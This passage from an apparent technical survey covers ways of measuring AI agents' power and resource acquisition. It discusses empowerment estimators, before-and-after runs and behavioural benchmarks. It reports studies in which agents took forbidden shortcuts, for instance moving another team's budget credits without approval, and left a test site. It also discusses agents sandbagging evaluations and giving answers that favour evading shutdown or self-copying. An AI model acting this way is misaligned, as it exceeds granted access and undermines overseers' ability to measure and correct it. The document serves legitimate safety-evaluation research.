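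The main danger in measuring resource acquisition is errors in the same direction across goals, since averaging over many goals largely cancels unrelated errors. For example, a critic that has never seen an agent with an administrator's password may underestimate the password's value for every goal.

#### Asking the agent

The easiest way to get a learned estimate is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tried this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), with three leading models from late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, another copy of the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

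| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise reports that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 simpler programming tasks, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

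The overestimate varies, so we can't count on it to cancel out when we compare two situations. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before any work had begun, Gemini's averaged 99%, so a password could hardly raise them. Claude's estimates fell as the work went on, in both successful and unsuccessful attempts. Three-quarters of the way through, they averaged 17%, which was too low.

Training can make these estimates more realistic. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for accurately forecasting whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based game. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this improvement to the agent learning that it usually fails. The agent also got better at recognising from the first step which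 tasks it would fail. It got no better at telling successful attempts from unsuccessful ones at the same task, except for some improvement early in the attempts in a second game. A before-and-after comparison needs this ability to distinguish between attempts at the same task, because the goal is the same in both situations.

The best results so far come from learning from previous attempts at the same task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network on records of what agents did and what happened in response. Given about 33 earlier attempts at a task, labelled as successes or failures, the network could rank a successful attempt above a failed one up to 95% of the time. It worked nearly as well for agents it had not seen in training, but on an unfamiliar set of tasks it did no better than an untrained network.

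This is stronger evidence than the tests on mathematics, because the network distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task. However, Gill and colleagues left out tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. If the agent cannot achieve a goal without the password, there are no earlier successes to learn from, and such goals are often the most important.

### Comparing the same agent before and after

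Given these problems, the most reliable approach is usually to run the agent itself from both situations:

1. Choose a set of goals, and decide how to check whether the agent has achieved each one.
2. Save a copy of the environment just before the acquisition and another just after it.
3. Start the same model from each copy, with the same instructions, memory and step limit. Freeze the model, so that it doesn't learn between runs.
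4. Run it several times on each goal from each copy, restoring the environment after every run.
5. Subtract the success rate before from the success rate after, goal by goal, and average the differences.

Suppose the evaluator runs each copy ten times on each of 40 goals. The average success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.55, a gain of 0.25, and the differences for individual goals have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√40 = 0.047, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.16 to 0.34. Comparing the copies goal by goal narrows the interval because differences in difficulty between goals cancel out.

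The interval is for the average gain over goals like these 40, so it is valid only if they are a fair sample. If ten of them are slight variations on the same task, the evaluator has fewer than 40 independent results and the interval should be wider.

Adding goals is usually better than repeating the same ones. Part of the standard deviation comes from the randomness of individual runs, and the rest from real differences between goals in how much the password helps. Doubling the runs per goal reduces only the first part, so in this example the interval would shrink from ±0.09 to ±0.08 at best. Doubling the goals takes the same total number of runs and would shrink it to about ±0.07.

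It also helps to run the whole procedure on two identical copies of the earlier environment, where the measured gain should be close to zero. If it isn't, something else differs between the two sets of runs, such as the speed of the computers.

The evaluator has to decide whether to let the agent obtain the password again during the "before" runs. If this is allowed, the comparison measures how much the agent gains from already having the password. If the evaluator blocks every way of getting it, the comparison measures the password's total value. A third option is to create an inaction baseline by saving a copy in which the agent did nothing during the time it would otherwise have spent obtaining the password.

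### What can go wrong

#### Cost

The example above takes 800 runs. In tests for *ProAct* (2026), a language model with 4 billion parameters took three to six seconds per step. At 50 steps per run, 800 runs would take 33 to 67 hours one after another, although an evaluator can do many runs at once.

To save time, *ProAct* replaces the language model with a program that chooses actions at random, which can finish more than 1,000 runs of the puzzle game 2048 in under three seconds. The value this program attains may be a reasonable guide in a game where random moves still make progress. It is useless for the website agent, because a program that types at random will never log in to the cloud account, so the estimate would give the password no value. Empowerment measures information instead of reward, so it doesn't need a set of goals, but it still requires a lot of data.

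#### Environments that are hard to copy

Copying an environment is quick if everything is on one computer. Chai and colleagues restored simulated phones and computers to a saved state in about three seconds, while repeating the ten steps that led there took 11 to 16 seconds. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can return to a saved state in milliseconds and start many copies from it at once.

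The copy has to include everything that affects what happens next. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a simple method for programming agents that saves the files after each turn, together with a matching record of what the agent has seen. It doesn't need to save the computer's working memory, because it forbids programs that keep running between turns. This restriction would be a problem for measuring power, since a background program may be the resource the agent has gained.

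Outside services are harder to restore than the agent's own computer. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a remote database and writes a report about the change on its own computer. Restoring the computer removes the report but leaves the database changed. The paper's system therefore records how to reverse each remote change, and reverses those changes when someone returns to an earlier state. In tests on system and database administration, it made tasks take 1% to 3% longer.

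This only works if the service has a way to reverse the change. An evaluator can't make a colleague forget an email, and two copies of an agent can't both spend the same $500. The evaluator also can't let an agent pursue some goals, such as theft, for real. The usual solution is to build imitation services, but the result then depends on how good the imitations are. If the evaluator can create many similar accounts, another solution is to give the password to a random half of the agents and try every goal in both groups.

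#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving its instructions or giving it better tools. Weak elicitation makes measured success rates too low, but it can make the measured gain from acquiring a resource either too low or too high. An agent that isn't told it has a password may never use it, so the gain will seem to be zero. But better instructions might also help the agent manage without the password. If they raised the success rate from 0.30 to 0.50 without the password and from 0.55 to 0.60 with it, the measured gain would fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

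Evaluators can repeat the comparison with two or three levels of elicitation and report each result. If they choose the best instructions separately for each situation, they should score those instructions on new runs to avoid reintroducing the best-of-many bias.

#### Deliberate underperformance

An agent may also do badly on purpose, for instance because it has inferred a high score will lead people to take the password away. A failure may therefore only show that the agent didn't try, though a success still shows that it can achieve the goal. The measured gain from the password will be too small if the agent holds back only when it has the password, and too large if it holds back more without it. More runs won't correct either error, because they only measure the same behaviour more precisely. The evaluator can instead compare the test results with the agent's record on similar work in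 ordinary use, where it may have less reason to hold back.

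## Estimating the option set from an agent's recorded actions

Comparing the website agent with and without its password takes hundreds of runs, two copies of the environment and a list of goals. Another approach leaves out the goals and measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens afterwards. An agent that can bring about many different outcomes probably has more options than one whose actions all lead to the same outcome. An evaluator can estimate this influence from the records the agent leaves as it works.

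### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure of this kind, empowerment, in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew leaves them better prepared. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single measure that would apply equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

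Empowerment comes from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n bits. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S′ is the amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the state before learning the action, and H(S′ | A) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all probability distributions over actions. A can also be a sequence of n actions, in which case S′ is the state n steps later.

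In a deterministic world, the action determines the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). This is largest when the agent reaches each outcome equally often, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose an agent has eight commands. Four open different folders, and the other four return the same error message. The agent can reach five distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Chance reduces empowerment. For example, if an agent can set a switch to on or off, but the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

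Salge and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent can perceive, so an agent that never observed its effects would have no empowerment, however large those effects were. An evaluator concerned about safety may prefer to count every change in the environment.

### Turner's counterexamples

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their counterexamples, it keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. The same happens for a hypothetical agent that starts in a hall with four rooms and must return to the hall after visiting any of them. After an odd number of steps, the agent can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number, it is always in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. POWER, by contrast, settles to a fixed value as γ approaches 1.

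Another counterexample compares two worlds in which the agent moves twice. In one world, it chooses left or right at the first step and has to stay on that side at the second. In the other, it can choose again. In both worlds, the agent can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit over either horizon. But if there is one reward on the left at the first step and another on the right at the second, only the agent that can choose again can collect both.

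As a possible repair, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the information that actions carry about the whole sequence of states, for policies that always make the same choice in the same state. The agent that chooses once then has 1 bit, and the agent that chooses twice has 2 bits because it can produce four sequences. The agent in the hall has 2 bits however far ahead one looks. Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it uses optimal value directly.

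The repair doesn't settle which outcomes count as different. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculated empowerment in a maze where an agent can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side has cheese, the other gives a shock, and the cue shows which is which. Once the agent goes left or right, it can't leave.

At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because going left and going right have the same chances of cheese and shock. After it sees the cue, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In a standard software version of the maze, the observations also include the agent's position, so every action has a different result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues had to build a simpler maze to see any change in empowerment. POWER has a similar problem if the state is an agent's full transcript.

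### Effective empowerment

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. Wilson and colleagues use Polani's example of a footballer who could send the ball in many directions. In front of an open goal, the player's preference for scoring leaves only one option. Likewise, an agent in the maze that always wants cheese will always look at the cue first, so it exercises 0 bits of influence at that step.

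Effective empowerment measures the information carried by the actions the agent actually takes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it as the average of

log₂ [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, and s\* is the state reached a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. The numerator is the chance of reaching s\* after taking a in s, and the denominator is the chance of reaching it from s when the agent acts as it usually does.

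Suppose an agent can make either of two choices, and each leads to a different future. If it makes them equally often, its effective empowerment is 1 bit. If it makes one choice 95% of the time, its effective empowerment falls to 0.29 bits, and if it always makes the same choice, it falls to 0. Its empowerment is 1 bit in all three cases. An agent that always uses a new password in the same way may therefore have gained many options that its effective empowerment doesn't reflect.

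In practice, evaluators give an agent different tasks in different runs, so it does different things on the same page. The calculation doesn't use the tasks, but the result still depends on them. If every run had the same task and the agent always approached it the same way, the result would be close to zero.

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a proxy for general capability. Their theoretical argument, adapted from earlier work on assisting people, is that an agent's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of its effective empowerment under three conditions: rewards are spread uniformly over states, the agent can reach every state, and it tends to choose actions that lead to more reward. The converse does not hold, since an agent can earn a high average reward with little effective empowerment.

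### How EELMA works

One could calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each state follows each action. This fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm called EELMA, which works as follows:

1. Record what the agent saw and did at each step of many runs, and pair each step with an observation from later in the same run.
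2. Use a pretrained language model to convert each text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Fine-tune the conversion during training, so that different descriptions of the same situation can get similar embeddings.
3. Train two scoring functions. One scores a possible later observation using only the current observation, and the other also uses the action. Each function learns to score the real later observation above the others in a batch of 256, an approach known as contrastive learning.
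4. Subtract the score that ignores the action from the score that includes it, and average the differences.

If training succeeds, each score approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely the later observation is than usual. Suppose the administrator's panel appears in 5% of all later observations. It appears 20% of the time after the agent sees a login page, and 80% of the time if the agent also types the right password. The two scores are log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 and log₂(0.80/0.05) = 4, so the difference is 2 bits. When the panel doesn't appear after the right password, which happens 20% of the time, the difference is log₂(0.20/0.80) = −2 bits. The average difference for typing the password is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 bits.

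Collecting the runs accounts for most of the cost. On mock websites, training EELMA added about 5% to the cost, and its estimates stabilised with about half of the data.

### Tests on games and websites

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two small games, a 5×5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between rods). In both games, they could calculate the true values by counting. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means they rank the states identically. An agent enclosed by fixed boxes scored low, and one that could move the boxes scored much higher.

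Song and colleagues then had a language model reword the descriptions of each state. On the grid, the typical error was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for counting. The results for the reworded Tower of Hanoi are harder to interpret, because they report a typical error of 0.13 bits but an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true average was 0.295 bits.

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly worked far worse. Given the definition and a summary of the agent's moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25.

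The score also depends heavily on the agent's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. A perfect player would have had the same options in both cases, because the games had not changed. As with bounded POWER, an evaluator measuring a gain in resources has to use the same agent before and after.

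The next test used WebArena, a set of mock websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. The rank correlation between effective empowerment and average discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of them, but the fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could navigate the shopping site well enough but had trouble reasoning about prices.

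Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Five simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, did worse, with correlations from −0.38 to 0.16. But with 16 points, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven. The drop from the single-site figures suggests that scores from different environments are not comparable.

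Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, where agents use software tools to help customers. On airline tasks, the models' EELMA scores were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 from smallest to largest, and the larger models also earned more reward. On retail tasks, where every model succeeded less than 8% of the time, the order of the scores was reversed. The smaller models made up varied invalid tool calls and got back varied error messages. EELMA counted these messages as influence because they depended on the agent's actions, although they were useless for the task.

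Another misleading score came from Qwen on WebArena's imitation of Reddit. Qwen did badly at the tasks but scored about as high on the measure as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the mock site, most often for the real Reddit, where it found many more pages to visit. Song and colleagues consider this a failure of the measure because the visits didn't help with the task. It is less clearly a failure if the goal is to measure power, since an agent that leaves its test environment really can reach more of the world. The made-up tool calls are a worse problem because they gave the agent no new abilities.

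### The login case

One test was closely related to resource acquisition. WebArena normally logs agents in automatically, but Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the administration site of a mock shop. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in with them before starting its task. The standard instructions included the address of that page.

GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and on none of 20 runs when it could not. GPT-4o-mini failed to log in on all 182 of its runs, even with that memory.

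Song and colleagues compared the scores of valid and invalid login entries for GPT-4o with memory, averaging within each run first. Valid entries averaged 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The following table gives the averages over individual entries, which are somewhat larger.

| Text entered | Valid (bits) | Number | Invalid (bits) | Number |
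|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 | 458 | 0.170 | 22 |
| Password | 0.210 | 244 | −0.152 | 265 |
| Both | 0.365 | 702 | −0.127 | 287 |

The difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant, partly because so few were invalid. Song and colleagues also point out that a valid username doesn't help the agent if the password is wrong.

This evidence is promising because EELMA had no information about which actions were logins or which entries were valid, but it should be treated with caution. True effective empowerment can't be negative, so the average error for invalid entries is at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the score for valid ones. Valid usernames also scored twice as high as valid passwords, although the password completes the login.

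The scores for valid entries were also not high in absolute terms. On the ordinary version of the same site, GPT-4o averaged 0.455 bits over all its actions. An alarm set to go off at 0.268 bits might therefore go off constantly, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because they come from different versions of the site. Testing EELMA as a monitor would require knowing how many ordinary clicks score as high as a login.

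Another problem with the definition is that an action scores highly if it makes the future different from what usually follows, whether or not the agent has more options afterwards. In the worked example, typing the right password raised the chance of reaching the panel from 20% to 80% and scored 1.2 bits. An action that raised the chance of a permanent lockout from 20% to 80% would get the same score. To find out whether logging in widened the agent's options, an evaluator should compare the agent's average effective empowerment in the situations before and after. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

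### Limits on estimating information

Batch size limits EELMA's contrastive training objectives, each of which compares the real later observation with the average for a batch that includes it. With 256 observations in the batch, the real one can contribute at most 256 times the average, so the objective can't exceed log₂ 256, or 8 bits. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the final estimate, which is a difference between raw scores, but once an objective is near its maximum, further training does little to produce finer distinctions.

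This can be a problem even when effective empowerment is well below 8 bits. Suppose each of 1,000 runs is about a different product. The current page then carries about 10 bits of information about later pages, because it shows which product the run is about. The function that ignores the action can already pick out the right page almost every time, so adding the action hardly improves the result, and EELMA may underestimate the action's influence.

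Other methods of estimation face a more general limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that guarantee, with 99% confidence and for any probability distribution, that the true mutual information is at least as large as the estimate. They proved that with N samples, such an estimate will almost never exceed about

2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

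With 1,000 samples, the limit is 27 bits, and with a million it is 47. If an agent can set 40 switches freely, its empowerment is 40 bits, and guaranteeing that figure would take at least 86,000 samples. For 80 switches, it would take at least 90 billion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information.

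The proof uses the fact that rare outcomes seldom repeat. If no outcome appears twice in N samples, the data look much the same whether there are somewhat more than N² equally likely outcomes or vastly more. A guarantee that holds for every distribution must therefore allow for the smaller number.

An evaluator who knows something about the environment can get around this. For example, if they know that the 80 switches work independently, they only need to test each one separately. McAllester and Stratos also note that estimates without guarantees can still be useful, and they propose one themselves. EELMA's estimate also has no guarantee. Its two training objectives are lower bounds on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound in either direction.

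### Attainment, revelation and empowerment

Even a perfect estimate of empowerment would not show whether an agent's influence is useful for achieving goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues addressed this in November 2026 by relating empowerment to Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is a person's discounted chance of achieving goal g.

The link is a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and everything that then happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. Under certain assumptions, the quantities form a chain:

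floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here uses whole sequences of states, as Turner and colleagues suggested, but unlike in their version, the person can make a different choice on returning to the same state. The influence exercised is the information that passes from actions to states under the person's actual behaviour.

The first inequality holds because success gives the goal away. Suppose a person has N equally likely goals and no outcome satisfies two of them. An observer who guesses the goal from the outcome will be wrong in at most a fraction e of cases, where e is 1 minus the average of C(g)^ζ. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives the floor:

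log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If the agent achieves each of two goals 90% of the time and ζ = 1, the floor is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If e is at least the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero.

The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, including the person's own.

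Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe two ways the chain can fail. The first is influence over things nobody cares about. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an assistant decides which controls work. If the assistant enables a board of seven switches but blocks the goals, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 possible sequences and an empowerment of 9 bits, but no goal is achievable and revelation is 0. If the assistant enables the goals instead, the person can achieve any of them, and revelation is 2 bits. Empowerment is only 3.7 bits, because there are only 13 sequences: reaching one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaching none. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore enable the switches and block the goals.

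The second is an interface that reveals goals without fulfilling them. Suppose a person has two goals and achieves whichever one they pursue 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% ends in the same failure for both goals. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the person's chance of success drops to zero, but revelation is still 0.9 bits because the outcome shows just as clearly which goal they were pursuing.

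The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, and no controls were swapped. The chain held in every state, with averages of 0.27 bits for the floor, 0.50 for revelation and 0.59 for empowerment. Yet the state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in only 58% of the environments.

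They also derived a second floor that allows goals to overlap and that an evaluator can calculate from ordinary records. It needs p, the share of runs in which the person achieves the goal they pursued, and q, the share of all the candidate goals that an average run satisfies, intended or not. Revelation is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If people achieve their goal 80% of the time and the average run satisfies two goals out of ten, the floor is 1.2 bits. The floor is also positive when people do worse than chance. If they never achieve the goal they pursue but the average run satisfies two of the ten, the floor is 0.32 bits. An evaluator should therefore check that p is greater than q before treating a positive floor as good news.

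### Applying a measure of human power to an AI

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for AI systems, which would preserve and increase people's power. They chose attainment over empowerment because they think the ability to achieve goals is a key part of what power means. Attainment can also account for people's mistakes.

They illustrate this with an AI system that decides how many options to offer a person. Each option leads to a different outcome, and the person is more likely to choose wrongly from a longer menu. With ζ = 2 and a moderately reliable person, the best menu has about six options. The table compares this menu with one of twenty options, without discounting.

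| Options | Chance of getting the intended outcome | Attainment measure (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |

An evaluator could apply the same formula to an AI agent, for which C(g) would be easier to estimate. Estimating C(g) for a person requires a model of how they would behave if they had each goal, but the before-and-after runs that estimate an AI agent's bounded POWER already measure it.

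The preference for reliable success is less suitable. Suppose the website agent has four possible goals, the last of which is dangerous. The password changes its success rates from 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. With ζ = 2, the agent's power rises from 0.08 to 0.89 bits. The dangerous goal accounts for only 0.03 bits of this, because squaring turns a success rate of 0.2 into 0.04. Giving little weight to a one-in-five chance is reasonable when measuring how well a person can run their life, but a one-in-five chance of theft is a serious risk.

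Swapping the controls also matters less for an AI agent. If someone swapped what the website agent's commands do, the agent could still bring about the same outcomes once it had learned the new arrangement. Similarly, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that when a training method has an agent invent its own goals, it doesn't matter which label goes with which outcome. For a person, the labels matter because they represent what the person wants. The useless switches are still a problem, since an AI agent can also have a great deal of influence over things that don't matter.

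People's power and an AI's power can also rise together. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and reports its findings to a person. If only the AI can understand some of them, it may gain more power than the person. An evaluator who measured only the person's power would see an improvement and miss the AI's larger gain.

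## Behavioural tests of resource acquisition in language-model agents

Evaluators who test today's agents for resource acquisition rarely estimate attainable value. They usually decide beforehand which acts count as acquisition, such as spending another team's budget or creating a spare administrator account, and then report how often agents perform them.

### Scoring games and written answers

One early benchmark did try to measure how much power an agent had. In MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, an agent plays text adventure games by choosing actions from a menu. The scenes carry labels for four kinds of power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, gives the formula for combining them:

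Power = average over playthroughs of (physical power + money + well-being + influence)

Each term is the total of one kind of power across all the scenes in a playthrough. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and behaved unethically most often.

The MACHIAVELLI score reflects the size of a gain, which most later tests do not measure. But it can only include power that someone has labelled, and adding money to influence requires deciding how much influence a given amount of money is worth. With attainable value, the goals determine this, because each resource counts for as much as it helps the agent achieve them.

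In InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues published in 2025, a model writes a response to one of 76 scenarios rather than playing a game. A second model grades whether the response shows "convergence", meaning behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people. The benchmark's six categories don't include resource acquisition as such. The closest are hacking computer systems and running extra copies of the AI.

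The UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval* re-implements the test. Its documentation compares GPT-4o's results with those from the original code. The results below are numbers of responses, converted from percentages.

| Category | Scenarios | Convergent, new version | Convergent, original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Running multiple copies | 13 | 11 | 10 |
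| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Strategically appearing aligned | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Hacking computer systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Deceptive behaviour | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 76 | 41 (54%) | 43 (57%) |

The totals are close, but the original code found almost twice as many convergent responses in one category. The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. In the new version, shutdown and copying account for 30 of the 41 convergent responses, so a test with more hacking scenarios would have made the same model look much safer.

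Small changes in wording can have an even larger effect. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short instructions to the end of each prompt. One encouraged the model to avoid disruptions and keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown, replication and the use of credentials. Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open-weight model, gave convergent responses 82% of the time with the first instruction and 3% with the second. The high rate with the first instruction may show only that the model follows instructions.

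The grader is another source of uncertainty. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 at 16 points in its training. With GPT-4o as the grader, the rate of convergent responses rose from 25% to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average, but on only 55% at the peak. That 55% is barely better than chance, because GPT-4o found convergence in 46% of the responses at the peak, and a second grader that ignored the responses would agree with it 46% to 54% of the time.

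At the end of training, the two graders agreed on 88% of responses, but GPT-4o found convergence in only 12% of them, so a second grader could have reached the same agreement by never finding any. The fall in convergence from 25% to 12% may still be real, since the same grader produced both figures, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of the model's true rate.

Written answers also can't show a gain in attainable value. A model may describe how it would copy itself to another server, but no copy exists afterwards, so the model can do no more than before.

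### Offering a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave agents real tools and watched what they did with them. The agents worked through a command line in small simulated workplaces with policies, logs and running services. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involve taking resources:

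- moving credits from another team's budget without the finance department's approval, to stop the agent's own cloud services from slowing down;
- submitting a training job under someone else's higher-priority account, to meet a deadline;
- transferring tokens from a restricted reserve, so that a ledger passes its audit.

The other four are overriding a maintenance stop, disabling the cost controls that would end a training run, interfering with the shutdown of a virtual machine, and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

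A program decides whether an agent took the shortcut, mainly by checking the state of the environment afterwards, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent explains itself. The prompt states the objective but not the shortcut, which the agent has to find in the files and tools.

Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, for 1,680 runs in total. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added after reading the transcripts. They report the counts in the first and last rows of the table below, and the other counts follow from the differences they report.

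| Variant | Shortcut | Runs with shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 |
| Monitored | Forbidden | 6 |
| Vague policy | Unclear | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden | 4 |
| Critical stakes, existential framing | Forbidden | 3 |
| Permission given | Permitted | 17 |
| Permission given, shortcut useless | Permitted | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

Of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% rate, 18 come from the two variants that permitted the shortcut, so the rate does not measure rule-breaking. In the four variants with a clear prohibition and a working official procedure, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate to 17.6%, while raising the stakes had no effect. When the shortcut was permitted, agents took it in 17 runs if it was useful and in 1 if it was useless. Because permission was the same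 in both variants, this is good evidence that usefulness affects whether agents take the shortcut.

The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and these two models account for 57 of the 86 cases. No other model exceeded 6.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. With 168 runs per model, zero cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the runs repeat the same seven tasks. The budget, maintenance stop and virtual machine tasks account for 73 cases. Only the budget task involves taking resources, so a model's overall rate is weak evidence of how readily it acquires them.

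In one version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were each still 500 credits short after they had tried scaling their services and requesting more budget. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tested whether simple controls would help. With the official procedure blocked on the three tasks above, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with each of three controls: a reminder to report obstacles, an explicit policy in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck. The last is the most interesting for designers because it gave the agents an acceptable way to finish without the missing resource, and they used it successfully in 14 of the 18 runs.

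### Flagging more access than the task needs

An evaluator can also flag anything that goes beyond what the task requires, without listing the forbidden acts in advance. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) asked models to maintain a Linux computer under the principle of least privilege, which says that users should have no more access than their work requires.

In each run, a model works through the same ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It writes its reasoning with every command and sees its test results as it goes. One task is to create a user who can read the system's logs but not change them. If the model also gives itself unlimited administrator access without a password, it has gone beyond the task. Some tasks need extra privileges, and using those does not count as going beyond the task.

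The test has five categories of power-seeking: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, modifying the environment and concealment. Resource acquisition includes hoarding, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data. More serious examples would be diverting computing power from other programs or taking money to buy cloud credits.

Azarm and colleagues varied two parts of the instructions. In half of the runs, they told the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In half of each group, they also told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Seven models completed ten runs in each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

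A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers upheld 40 of the flags, or 1.4% of tasks. The threat of termination did not increase the number of flags. The judge flagged 2.0% of tasks with neither warning and 1.0% with the threat alone. The rates differed more between models than between these conditions.

| Model | Tasks flagged | Rate after correction | Average resource-acquisition score (0 to 1) |
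|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 5.56% | 0.003 |
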